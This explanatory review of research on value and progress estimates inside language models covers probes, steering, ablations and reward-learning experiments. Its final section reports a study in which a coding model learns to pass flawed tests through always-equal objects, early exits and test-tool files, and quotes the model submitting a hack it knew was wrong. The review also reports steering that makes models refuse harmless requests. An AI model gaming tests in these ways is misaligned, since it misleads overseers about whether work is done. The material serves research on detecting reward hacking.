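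In runs without an announcement, the researchers shifted the model's hidden state along the direction by as much as a bad announcement normally does, and 3.8% of the model's moves changed. Shifts of the same size along random directions changed at most 1%, so the direction passed the usual test. But the bad announcement itself changed about 41% of moves, so most of its effect must have come from something other than this direction. Removing the direction confirmed this, because the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements only fell from 0.313 to 0.303 on the researchers' measure. Removing similar directions at three layers also made little difference.

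These removals affected only the token at which the model chose its move, so the model may have retrieved the news from earlier tokens. Even so, the experiment shows that steering along a direction can change a model's decisions even if information doesn't normally reach those decisions through that direction. Jiang and colleagues added the value axis but never removed it, so their results don't show that Qwen ordinarily relies on it.

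Accurate decoding does not guarantee that steering will help, as Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with a tiny model trained on arithmetic puzzles.

### Training can raise the reading without improving the work

Jiang and colleagues next asked whether training on preferences moves the axis. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After training, the models picked their word in 88% of trials, up from 27%.

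The researchers then inserted each word from a list into the model's reply, one at a time, and measured the reading along the axis at that word. Before training, the preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials, which is close to chance for lists of four or five words. After training, the share was 36.2%, with increases in 44 of the 50 models. The effect extended to ordinary sentences, where the reading rose about 25 times as much on the preferred word as on other words. In ten models trained to avoid a word, that word had the lowest reading in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9% before training.

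The axis moved under DPO even though DPO never refers to it, which suggests a connection between what a model has learned to prefer and how confident it is. The connection is loose, however. The models picked their word in 88% of trials, but that word had the highest reading in only 36.2%. In at least half of all trials, then, they picked a word that another word outscored, so the axis can't be deciding the choice.

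Where the word appeared also mattered. In the user's message, the preferred word had the highest reading about as often after training as before (20.2% and 19.3% in ten of the models). For comparison, Jiang and colleagues built another direction by contrasting the paragraph that followed the first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. The preferred word's reading on that direction rose in both the user's message and the reply. Steering a listed word in the user's message along this direction made the original Qwen pick it more often (44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%), but steering it along the value axis did not. The researchers conclude that the comparison direction reflects how good a thing is, while the value axis reflects how the model's own reply is going.

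The training also had a side effect on code. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the programs had fewer lines, comments and type hints. Other words had no such effect, and when models trained to avoid a word had to use it, their programs got longer. Steering produces the same change in style. Putting "keyboard" in a function's name doesn't make the function more likely to work, but a model trained to prefer that word writes the function with less explanation, as though it were more confident in the result. An overseer who read the axis on such code would see a high value caused by the name.

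In another test, the axis moved as a value estimate should. Fine-tuning on solutions to GSM8K or to a set of science questions raised the axis reading on correct answers to new questions from the same set, but not on a harder mathematics set. Either greater competence or greater familiarity with how the solutions are written would explain this.

### Does a good policy need to know its value?

Xu and colleagues begin with a theoretical reason to expect value information in a language model. It comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns credit for keeping its choices varied as well as for reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of choosing token a at point s, and V*(s) the value before the choice. The best policy then satisfies

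log π*(a|s) = (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / τ,

where the temperature τ sets how much variety counts. The probability of each token depends on how much better or worse it is than the position as a whole. A model that assigns such probabilities well, the argument runs, has probably computed something about value along the way.

However, the formula contains only the difference between Q* and V*. Suppose a model has one token left to write and two options, and τ is 0.1. On one question the options have a 0.9 and a 0.7 chance of being right, and on another 0.3 and 0.1. The better option leads by 0.2 on both questions, so it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The policy therefore chooses it 88% of the time on both, although the model's prospects are good on one and poor on the other. To choose well, a policy needs only the difference in value between the options, not the overall chance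 of success. Since each token extends the text, Q*(s, a) equals the value of the next state, so the difference in the formula is something like a TD error.

V* also differs slightly from the chance of success, because it includes the credit for variety. On the first question, V* is about 0.91, higher than the chance of success for either option, while the policy would succeed about 88% of the time. Real language models are also not optimal in this sense. Even if the value could be calculated from a model's probabilities and rewards, it might not appear in the hidden states in a form that the model uses. Xu and colleagues offer the argument as motivation for the search and say that it isn't a rigorous proof.

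### Value neurons

In Xu and colleagues' usage, a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden state. To find the coordinates that predict value, they trained a small neural network on the hidden states at one layer so as to make its own TD errors small. Leaving out a negligible discount, the quantity to minimize is

L = (V(s₁) − V(s₀))² + (V(s₂) − V(s₁))² + … + (R − V(s_T))²,

where s₀ is the prompt, s_T the finished answer and R the reward. A simple critic compares every prediction with the final reward. Here each prediction has to agree with the next one and only the last has to agree with the reward, so information about the outcome works its way back from the end. Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe that aims directly at the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question.

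Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates by the size of their weights in the probe and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With 99% removed, the probe predicted the outcome from the prompt about as well as before. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, that leaves about 36 of 3,584 coordinates. The pattern held in models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters and in mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The remaining coordinates, which they call value neurons, also overlapped between datasets more than expected by chance.

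When the reward is 1 or 0, a single probability summarizes everything a hidden state contains about the outcome. A few coordinates could hold that probability, which makes the sparseness less surprising. The pruning shows only that these coordinates are sufficient. The other 99% may contain the same information, since hidden states often represent the same thing in many places.

Value neurons read at the prompt had the average AUROC of 0.67 given earlier, across four models and two datasets. On the same data, the linear probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged 0.60, and the models' stated confidence averaged 0.52. The value neuron figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best level of pruning in each case. On both datasets, question length predicted the smallest model's success better than the neurons did.

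Readings at the prompt can't show progress. At the last token of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but that test still compares answers across different questions.

### Dopamine neurons

To study progress, Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict each paragraph's TD error from the average hidden state within the paragraph. They measured the TD error by repeated continuations. They called the coordinates that predict it "dopamine neurons" because dopamine neurons in animals behave similarly to a TD error, firing more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse.

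This is a much more direct test of whether the hidden states reflect progress, because the measured TD errors come from continuing the same attempt. The relationship is real but weak. Xu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.28 across all layers, counting only paragraphs that moved the value by more than 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced the correlation to 0.15. An overseer following a live attempt could not tell which paragraphs had passed the threshold. As with the value neurons, pruning most of the coordinates made little difference.

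The paper illustrates the idea with coordinate 1517 in layer 5. On one problem the model unexpectedly solved, this coordinate peaked when the model found the key step and again when it derived the final result. On another problem, which the model seemed likely to solve but got wrong, the coordinate dipped at the mistake. The same coordinate was among the top 50 in its layer on another mathematics dataset. These cases were hand-picked, so they show a dopamine neuron at its best.

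Xu and colleagues also used the probe to guide the model. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidate continuations, and a search program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. The table shows the share of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged over three models.

| How the program chose | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most probable token each time, one candidate | 61.3% |
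| At random among the candidates | 66.1% |
| The model's own P(True) judgment | 67.3% |
| Dopamine probe | 72.3% |

The probe scored highest for each model, but it beat the best alternative by only 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 percentage points. For one model, always taking the most probable token scored 69.6%, random choice scored 77.3% and the probe scored 79.6%, so a change in sampling that used no information about success mattered more than the probe. More encouragingly, a probe trained on MATH500 also helped on GSM8K, with 94.4% solved, compared with 90.7% for random choice. The search shows that the hidden states contain some usable information about which paragraph is better, but the search program, not the model, acted on that information, and the model might never do so unaided.

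### What happens when the value neurons are set to zero

Xu and colleagues found evidence through ablation that the model itself needs these coordinates. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning and set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. Before ablation, the model solved 75.2% of MATH500. The table compares its accuracy after this ablation with its accuracy after removing the same number of coordinates chosen at random, by Wanda (a standard method for finding important parts of a network), or by a probe for the next token instead of the reward.

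| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Wanda | Next-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% | 76.4% |

The model clearly uses these coordinates, but the experiment doesn't show what for. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on other attempts might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. In many language models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest on almost any input. If one of these is normally near 50 and a typical coordinate is near 1, setting the large one to zero moves the hidden state about 50 times as far as zeroing the typical one. Removing the same number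 of coordinates can therefore disturb the hidden state by very different amounts.

Some of the controls count against this explanation. The same selection procedure, applied to the next-token probe, picked coordinates that could be removed harmlessly. Removing coordinates with especially large activations left accuracy at 76.0%, and removing "rogue dimensions", which dominate comparisons between hidden states, lowered it only to 65.8%. However, Xu and colleagues ran the last two controls only in layer 2, where removing the value neurons did the least damage. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but don't report its results.

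Even if size played no part, a drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the model had lost an estimate of value. A coordinate usually contributes to many features, and the probe uses whichever coordinates help it predict success. Suppose some of them encode that a problem is about remainders. That information helps the probe if the model is bad at such problems, and the model needs the same information to solve them. Setting these coordinates to zero would ruin both the solution and the probe's prediction, even if the model had never estimated its chances.

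A model that had lost only its sense of progress should persist with hopeless approaches or abandon good ones, and its confidence should no longer match its results, but it should still be able to do a short calculation. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests a more general breakdown. To distinguish the two, one could remove only the part of the hidden state that predicts value, compare the result with control changes of the same size, and check whether the model still solves easy problems while its backtracking and confidence are no longer related to success.

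Xu and colleagues looked for a more specific effect by comparing reasoning with factual recall. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. These results rule out a complete breakdown from removing that layer's value neurons, but they are still consistent with a mild general impairment, because recalling a fact takes few tokens and reasoning takes many. If the damage caused an answer-ruining error at 1% of tokens, a ten-token answer would avoid such errors 90% of the time and a 200-token solution only 13% of the time.

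In a 14-billion-parameter model, removing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers also changed when coordinate 1517 peaked and dipped, while removing the same number of random coordinates had little effect on the timing. The same objection applies here, because serious damage to early processing would disturb many later coordinates whether or not they belong to a system for tracking reward.

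### How the two kinds of reading compare

The value axis and the value neurons are defined differently, despite the shared name. Jiang and colleagues built the axis without any record of Qwen's own successes and failures, and it has no natural scale, so its readings can be ranked but none corresponds to, say, an 80% chance of success. The readings best match how sure the model says it is and whether it carries on or reconsiders. The value neurons come from a probe fitted to graded attempts, so the probe's output is meant as an expected reward. But Xu and colleagues tested it mostly at the prompt, where it shows how likely the model is to solve a question of that kind.

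A researcher could test whether the axis contains a value estimate in the strict sense by reading it at points where the value has been measured by sampling repeated continuations, and comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. Jiang and colleagues didn't run this test. Xu and colleagues made the closest comparison, using their dopamine probe, and found a weak relationship. On present evidence, it is safer to call the axis a measure of confidence that influences persistence. It could still be useful to an overseer, as long as nobody mistakes it for the chance of success.

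Both experiments also used a grader that rewarded exactly what the task asked for, which was meeting the criterion in the guessing game and giving the correct answer in mathematics. They therefore could not distinguish a direction that followed the grader's approval from one that followed correctness.

Results from a single 8-billion-parameter model are enough to show that a language model can have a direction that correlates with its stated confidence and that changes whether it persists when steered, but not that most models have one. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the axis in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where it reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on new criteria, but they steered only Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues found value neurons in several model families, so the neurons are unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the team ran ablations on only two related Qwen models and studied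 none with more than 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues extend the link between confidence and backtracking to three 32-billion-parameter models, two of them built on Qwen.

None of these experiments involved an agent working for hours with tools, where tracking progress would matter most and success depends on events outside the text. An overseer of such an agent would have to compute the direction again in that model and test it against measured outcomes on that kind of work. Xu and colleagues add that probes like theirs may need retraining whenever the policy changes substantially.

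## Does reinforcement learning create the estimate?

The experiments examined the internals of most models only after training had finished, so the results don't show where the estimate came from. If reinforcement learning builds the estimate from scratch, the estimate should match the grader's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, because they are its only source. If the estimate already exists after pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text, it may reflect a broader notion of success, and an overseer could look for it even in models that never received a reward. The table lists what to expect in each case.

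| Origin | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Built by training | No general estimate of success | A new estimate of whatever the grader rewards |
| Already there | An estimate that already affects behaviour | The same estimate, which now also responds to what training rewarded |
| Already there, then sharpened | A less accurate estimate | The same estimate, which now separates success from failure better |

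### Early searches for reward inside models

In early work, researchers asked only whether a trained model contains anything like its reward. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), so the researchers knew how each word affected the reward. They used the term "learned feedback patterns" for the patterns of activity that a model acquires in such training and that improve its score.

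To look for these patterns, they used texts that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" or "awful". They passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a vector as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret. They took the distance between the results for "great" and "okay" as the implied reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implied penalty for "awful". They then trained a linear probe to predict these numbers and compared its predictions with the word list.

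The agreement was slight. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair, was 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023 for the three models. A probe with random weights scored −0.037. Ignoring ties, the highest value, 0.093, means the probe ordered about 55% of word pairs correctly. One probe gave "precious" a negative score, although the list rates it at +2.7.

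Marks and colleagues used preference training to make some models more helpful and others more toxic. Probes then did a coarser task, classifying text as rewarded or penalized, with at least 99.8% accuracy. But a probe could do this by recognizing toxic language, which a model can probably represent before any such training. Ruling this out would require testing the same probe on the same model before feedback training, since a comparison with random weights can't do so.

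Game-playing agents seemed a better place to look for value itself. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, used PPO to train agents to play the video game Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent with one network for choosing moves and a separate critic, and suspected that the first network also needed some representation of value. To find it without labels, they used the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. If f(s) is a probe's reading of a position from one side and f(s′) its reading from the other, the two should add up to zero. The probe therefore minimized

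L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²],

where the part weighted by α keeps it from reading 0 everywhere.

This worked in the late layers of the critic. In the network that chose the moves, the probe instead tracked which side the ball was on or approaching, and only probes trained on the critic's outputs recovered value. The formula helps explain why. The ball's side changes sign when the players swap places, so a probe that outputs +1 for one side and −1 for the other has zero loss. In an even rally the true value is near 0 for both players, so a probe that outputs the value has a loss of about 2α. Minimizing the loss therefore favours the ball's position over the value. The project was exploratory, and the researchers did not calculate their probes' accuracy.

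In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reinforcement learning. The network stores its planned moves as activations and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Negative activations can spread back along a plan and erase its last steps, which lets another plan emerge. This network never learned from text, so reinforcement learning can evidently build a mechanism for abandoning bad plans by itself. A language model has already learned a great deal before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may not need to build one.

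### Prediction errors in a model trained on text

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) soon used sparse autoencoders to find something closer to value in a language model. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. The model played a small game within the prompt. In each of 30 rounds, it chose left or right to reach one of two states, then left or right again to get a reward. The first seven rounds used random moves.

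The model often learned the best choices. Q-learning, a method that updates the value of each action using TD errors, described its behaviour better than a formula that uses only the immediate reward. One autoencoder feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, which in this game also includes any reward just received. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model played worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature least correlated with TD errors did not make the model's choices look less like Q-learning.

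In a second task, the model had to predict how another agent would move through a five-by-five grid. Removing four features that followed TD errors made its predictions clearly worse, while removing control features had little effect.

These experiments show that a model can compute prediction errors for rewards listed in a prompt, but they don't show that it can estimate its own chance of solving a problem. Demircan and colleagues also found similar signals when the model learned the structure of a graph with no rewards at all. Pretraining may supply a general way of learning from surprises that also works for rewards.

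### A maze with neutral emoji

Ordinary training mixes reward with the meaning of the text. For example, a model rewarded for polite answers is also exposed to many words with pleasant associations. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to isolate the reward. Li, Chen and colleagues based their maze with the wind on the conference version of that paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*.

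In the original experiment, a language model moves through a maze of emoji by choosing one of four directions at each step. In one version, reaching a triangular ruler earns 20 points, reaching a card index costs 10, and each step onto an ordinary tile, a receipt, costs 0.1. The researchers call the rewarded tile Gold, the punished one Mold and the ordinary one Path. They trained several models on the maze and averaged the hidden states for choices that led to each kind of tile. From these averages they computed

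reward vector = Gold − (Mold + Path)/2,

punishment vector = Mold − (Gold + Path)/2.

After maze training, the reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely and aligned with directions for negative emotions, while the reward vector did the reverse. Vectors calculated the same way before training hardly separated positive from negative emotions.

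Models might still associate rulers with something good, such as precision. To check, Han and colleagues swapped which emoji earned the reward and which earned the penalty, and the effects remained. The effects also remained across different model families, model sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Effects outside the maze

The researchers then steered models with the vectors on unrelated tasks. The punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express less confidence, backtrack excessively and refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Jiang and colleagues found similar effects with the value axis, but the maze vectors change mood and willingness to help as well as persistence.

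The vectors also track success on ordinary questions. On mathematics and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the reward vector had a higher reading on correct answers and the punishment vector on wrong ones. These differences remained among answers given with similar confidence, such as 80%, so the vectors don't measure confidence alone. But the right and wrong answers being compared could come from different questions, so the readings might partly reflect which questions are hard.

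In the most important test, Han and colleagues took vectors from a model trained on the maze and added them to the original model, which had not been trained on it. The same four effects appeared. The vectors also tracked whether answers were correct in the original model, but they didn't distinguish good moves from bad ones in the maze, whose rewards that model had never learned. Many of the original models had already been through other post-training, so this result alone doesn't show that the direction came from pretraining. But the effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained.

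Han and colleagues conclude that post-training "recruited, rather than created" a representation of how well things are going for the system's goals. On this reading, the direction and its effects on behaviour exist before maze training, which then associates the ruler with one end of the direction and the card index with the other. Reward may not be necessary, since the effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.

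Even if reinforcement learning recruits the direction, the policy may not depend on it. In the maze with the wind, removing a similar direction hardly changed the model's moves.

### How opposite are the two vectors?

In a public discussion of the paper, a reader asked Han why the comparison group for each vector included choices that led to Path. Without them, the vectors would be exact opposites, since Gold − Mold is the negative of Mold − Gold. With Path included, the vectors need not be exact opposites, but they are still biased towards opposite directions. Suppose the averages for Gold, Mold and Path are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that no group resembles another. The vectors are then (1, −½, −½) and (−½, 1, −½), and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, even though Gold and Mold are not opposites.

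Han replied that the Path average lies between the other two, though the three form more of a triangle than a straight line. The vectors also stay nearly opposite when the researchers subtract only Path from each. In the example, subtracting only Path gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of +0.5, so the method itself can't produce a strongly negative cosine.

The bias matters more for a replication by David Africa, *functional-wellbeing*, which uses the same maze and computes vectors the same way. For Qwen3-4B, the cosine in the later layers was −0.54, about what three unrelated groups would give if the method weights them equally. Qwen3-14B provides better support, with a cosine of +0.15 early in training and −0.86 later, when the model had mastered the maze. The later value is close to the −0.85 that Africa cites from the original paper. A Llama model that failed to master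 the maze ended at +0.09. These are only a few runs, but they suggest that the vectors become opposite as a model learns which tiles to seek and which to avoid.

The reader also asked whether the vectors follow the total reward of a route or only its last tile. Suppose two routes end on Gold, one after 10 ordinary steps for 19 points and the other after 60 for 14 points. The vectors should separate these routes only if they follow total reward. Han didn't know the answer, but expected the vectors to separate high-reward from low-reward routes and planned to run the test.

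Even a positive result wouldn't establish that the vectors measure value. Value includes only future reward, so just before the last step it is about 20 on both routes. A vector that distinguished the routes at that point would be tracking the total reward for the route, including points already lost. A test for value would have to compare positions with the same past reward but different expected future reward.

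The reader also asked whether the trained models see themselves as seeking Gold. Han had included some questions about this in the tests but found the results unclear, and doubted that the models like the emoji outside the maze.

### What "functional welfare" means

Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis. They use "welfare" to mean how well or badly things are going for a system's goals, and "functional" to limit the claim to behaviour. A model steered towards the punishment end behaves as if its goals were going badly. They don't claim that the model feels anything or has moral status, and they allow that functional welfare may be only part of what reward acts on.

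Welfare in this sense is broader than a value estimate. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a proposal for follow-up research, argues that the axis combines the model's ability to register that it is failing with a reaction that goes beyond what the failure warrants, such as refusing a harmless request. An overseer can't tell from a low reading alone which of these has changed.

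Under the proposal, developers should also avoid training a model to raise the reading. If a model were trained so that its hidden states on failed attempts resembled those on successful ones, it might refuse less and sound more cheerful, but it might also become worse at detecting its own failures.

### Built, inherited or sharpened

The pretrain-only results are the best evidence that something like this estimate exists before reinforcement learning. Pretraining could plausibly produce it because text is full of people trying to do things, and a model can predict the next line of a student's proof or a bug report more easily if it represents whether the attempt is going well. At first, this representation would be about the people in the text. Post-training might then apply it to the model's own work, though none of these experiments shows that step directly.

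Xu and colleagues compared two models trained with reinforcement learning from the same Qwen base model. The models' value neurons overlapped more than chance would predict, as we would expect if both inherited them from the base model. This fits the account but doesn't prove it. Similar training from the same starting weights could also produce similar neurons, and coordinates with unusually large activations might stay in place for reasons unrelated to value. Looking for the neurons in the base model would be a more direct test.

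Jiang and colleagues found their value axis without training a model on the game, but Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, and they didn't study when the axis arose. Some of the axis's behaviour seems to come from post-training, since the base model's readings did not separate precise requests from open-ended or politically sensitive ones. Preference training can also raise the reading on an arbitrary word, so what a direction inherited from pretraining responds to can still change.

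Its effect on behaviour can change too. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to a reasoning model built from that base model. Adding the same direction to the base model doesn't cause backtracking, so pretraining supplied the representation and later training connected it to the behaviour. The reasoning model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, so this case, like the supervised version of the maze, doesn't show an effect specific to reinforcement learning.

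There is less evidence on whether training improves the estimate. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on GSM8K. They planted mistakes in the reasoning and trained probes to detect them. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all checkpoints and three types of mistake, a spread smaller than the measurement uncertainty. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the result may not hold when training improves a model more. Recognizing a planted mistake is also a different task from predicting one's own success.

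Training did change the model's activations at the final answer token, where another probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The same probe was near chance on the reasoning steps. This result doesn't show what changed, but Kumaran and colleagues found a stored judgment close to the end of the answer in other models, so that would be a natural place to test for a better estimate. A probe for success in the arithmetic game Countdown did improve after reinforcement learning, so whether training sharpens the estimate may depend on the task or on how much the model learns.

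An origin in pretraining gives an overseer only limited assurance, because reinforcement learning can change what the estimate responds to. The direction in the maze existed before reinforcement learning, but it came to respond to the triangular ruler emoji only because the grader gave points for it. When the researchers moved the points to the other emoji, the direction came to respond to that one instead.

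## Does the estimate follow the task or the grader?

In the emoji maze, earning points was the whole task, so the direction that moved with the points could have been tracking either the grader's approval or real success. To tell the two apart, researchers need attempts that the grader accepts even though the task isn't done, and two readings of each attempt.

### The gap between two readings

Suppose an overseer has two accurate probes. One reads the model's estimate that the task is solved, and the other reads its estimate that the grader will accept the answer. The table shows possible readings for three attempts.

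| Attempt | Solved | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hack | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

An overseer can identify the hack only from the gap between the "accepted" and "solved" estimates, because its "accepted" estimate looks like the honest solution's and its "solved" estimate looks like the ordinary failure's.

The two readings also limit how likely a hack can be. If C stands for a correct answer and A for an accepted one, the chance that an answer is wrong but accepted lies between

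max(0, P(A) − P(C)) and min(P(A), 1 − P(C)).

For the hack in the table, that chance is between 0.8 and 0.9, and for the other two attempts it is between 0 and 0.1. The range is much wider for middling readings. If both probes read 0.5, the chance could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so a gap of zero doesn't rule out a hack.

An honest mistake produces no gap between the probes. For example, if a model writes a buggy program that passes three weak tests, and it believes the program is correct, both probes will read 0.9. The gap can therefore reveal that a model expects credit for work it represents as wrong, but it can't detect all the wrong work that earns credit. A large negative gap would also be useful, because it would mean the model expects the grader to reject a correct answer, perhaps because of a faulty test.

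Ordinary training data is poorly suited to training one probe on the grader's verdicts and another on those of a stricter check. If the verdicts differ on only 10 of 1,000 attempts, the two probes have the same labels for the other 990 and will learn nearly the same thing. Researchers need many attempts on which the verdicts differ. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, produced such attempts by training models on tests with deliberate loopholes.

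### Training on tests with loopholes

The paper's title names an ability, PRIME for short. A model with this ability can judge whether a solution does the task, predict whether the grader will accept it, and work out how to get a solution accepted without doing the task. An honest model could use the same ability to write programs that satisfy both the grader and the task.

Beigi and colleagues trained several models and studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model most closely. They trained it with GRPO on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests its program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the testing tool behaves. The model saw the problem statements but not the tests or any description of the loopholes.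 The researchers used a complete test suite, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the programs worked. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. On the complete suite, it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks.

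To track the three parts of the ability, the researchers showed each checkpoint the same tasks and solutions. They asked whether each solution solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass despite failing the task. Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every reply from 0 to 5. After the researchers reduced the scores to high or low, human auditors agreed with the two models on 92% of a sample.

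The researchers also looked for each part in the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its reply. Their probe for each part was the direction from the average hidden state before low-scoring replies to the average before high-scoring ones. They built the probes at step 200 and applied them unchanged to earlier checkpoints. The table shows when each part crossed the researchers' threshold and how well the probes predicted high scores on new examples.

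| Part of the ability | Onset in replies | Onset in hidden states | AUROC | AUROC, unseen type of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | step 27 | step 22 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Predicting the grader | step 47 | step 43 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning about exploits | step 103 | step 96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Sustained hacking began around step 164, when the hack rate first reached 25% for two evaluations in a row. All three parts were in place well before then, but some hacking came even earlier. In one example from the paper, the model was already using the always-equal object at step 40, about 60 steps before it could reliably explain exploits. So understanding came before frequent hacking, but it is unclear whether the first hacks required any understanding.

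In that example, the model's view of its own hack also changed during training. At step 40, it treated the always-equal object as a legitimate way to match the target. By step 140, it wrote that the object didn't solve the problem but added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." The same change appeared across a fixed set of hacks. The share that the model defended as correct in its reasoning fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, and the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. On the two readings, most hacks looked like honest solutions early in training, and the gap opened only later. An overseer relying on the gap would have missed many of the early hacks.

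### What the PRIME probes read

A high reading on either of the first two probes means that the model is about to give a definite assessment, which could be favorable or unfavorable. The probes therefore don't supply the readings "solved" and "accepted", despite their AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.90. This follows from how the judges scored the replies. A reply earned a high score for correctness if it gave a clear, specific assessment, whatever the verdict. "This is right, because it handles every case" and "this is wrong, because it never sorts the list" could both earn a 5. The score for predicting the grader worked the same way.

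The judges also didn't see any test results, so they could give a high score to a confident reply that was wrong. The labels come from two other models' judgments of what the model writes when asked. A probe trained on them predicts the model's next reply, so it reproduces any errors or omissions in what the model says about the program.

The questions may account for part of the signal. They mention a limited evaluator, and one asks directly about exploits, so the hidden state at the end of the question doesn't show that the model thinks about these things unprompted. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the exploit recognition in the model's replies was missing from its reasoning when it wrote programs. The model may have known about some of these exploits without mentioning them, but it may have recognized others only because it was asked.

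A simpler explanation for the AUROCs, though probably not a complete one, is that the probes recognize suspicious code. An always-equal object is easy to spot, and it gives the model a mechanism to describe. But the probes still worked on solutions that weren't hacks, and their AUROC fell by only about 0.04 when the test examples used a type of exploit missing from the data used to build the probes.

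The researchers had both test verdicts for every program, so they could have tested the gap directly by training one probe on each verdict and applying both probes while the model was writing. The probes they built show, less specifically, that a model trained on flawed tests develops a representation of how well it can discuss correctness, grading and exploits.

### Forecasting hacking

A less specific signal can still give early warning. Beigi and colleagues defined a PRIME score as the share of a fixed set of hacks on which the model's replies earned at least 4 for all three parts. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. For 200 checkpoints from before that point, the next table shows the average hack rate 20 steps later, grouped by current hack rate and PRIME score.

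| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had a high PRIME score went on to hack more than checkpoints that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score. Ranking them by current behaviour alone would have given the wrong order. However, the comparison accounts for the current hack rate but not the training step. A checkpoint with a high score may just be further along in training, and nearly every run in this setup ends in hacking. A forecast for a new kind of training could not rely on that pattern.

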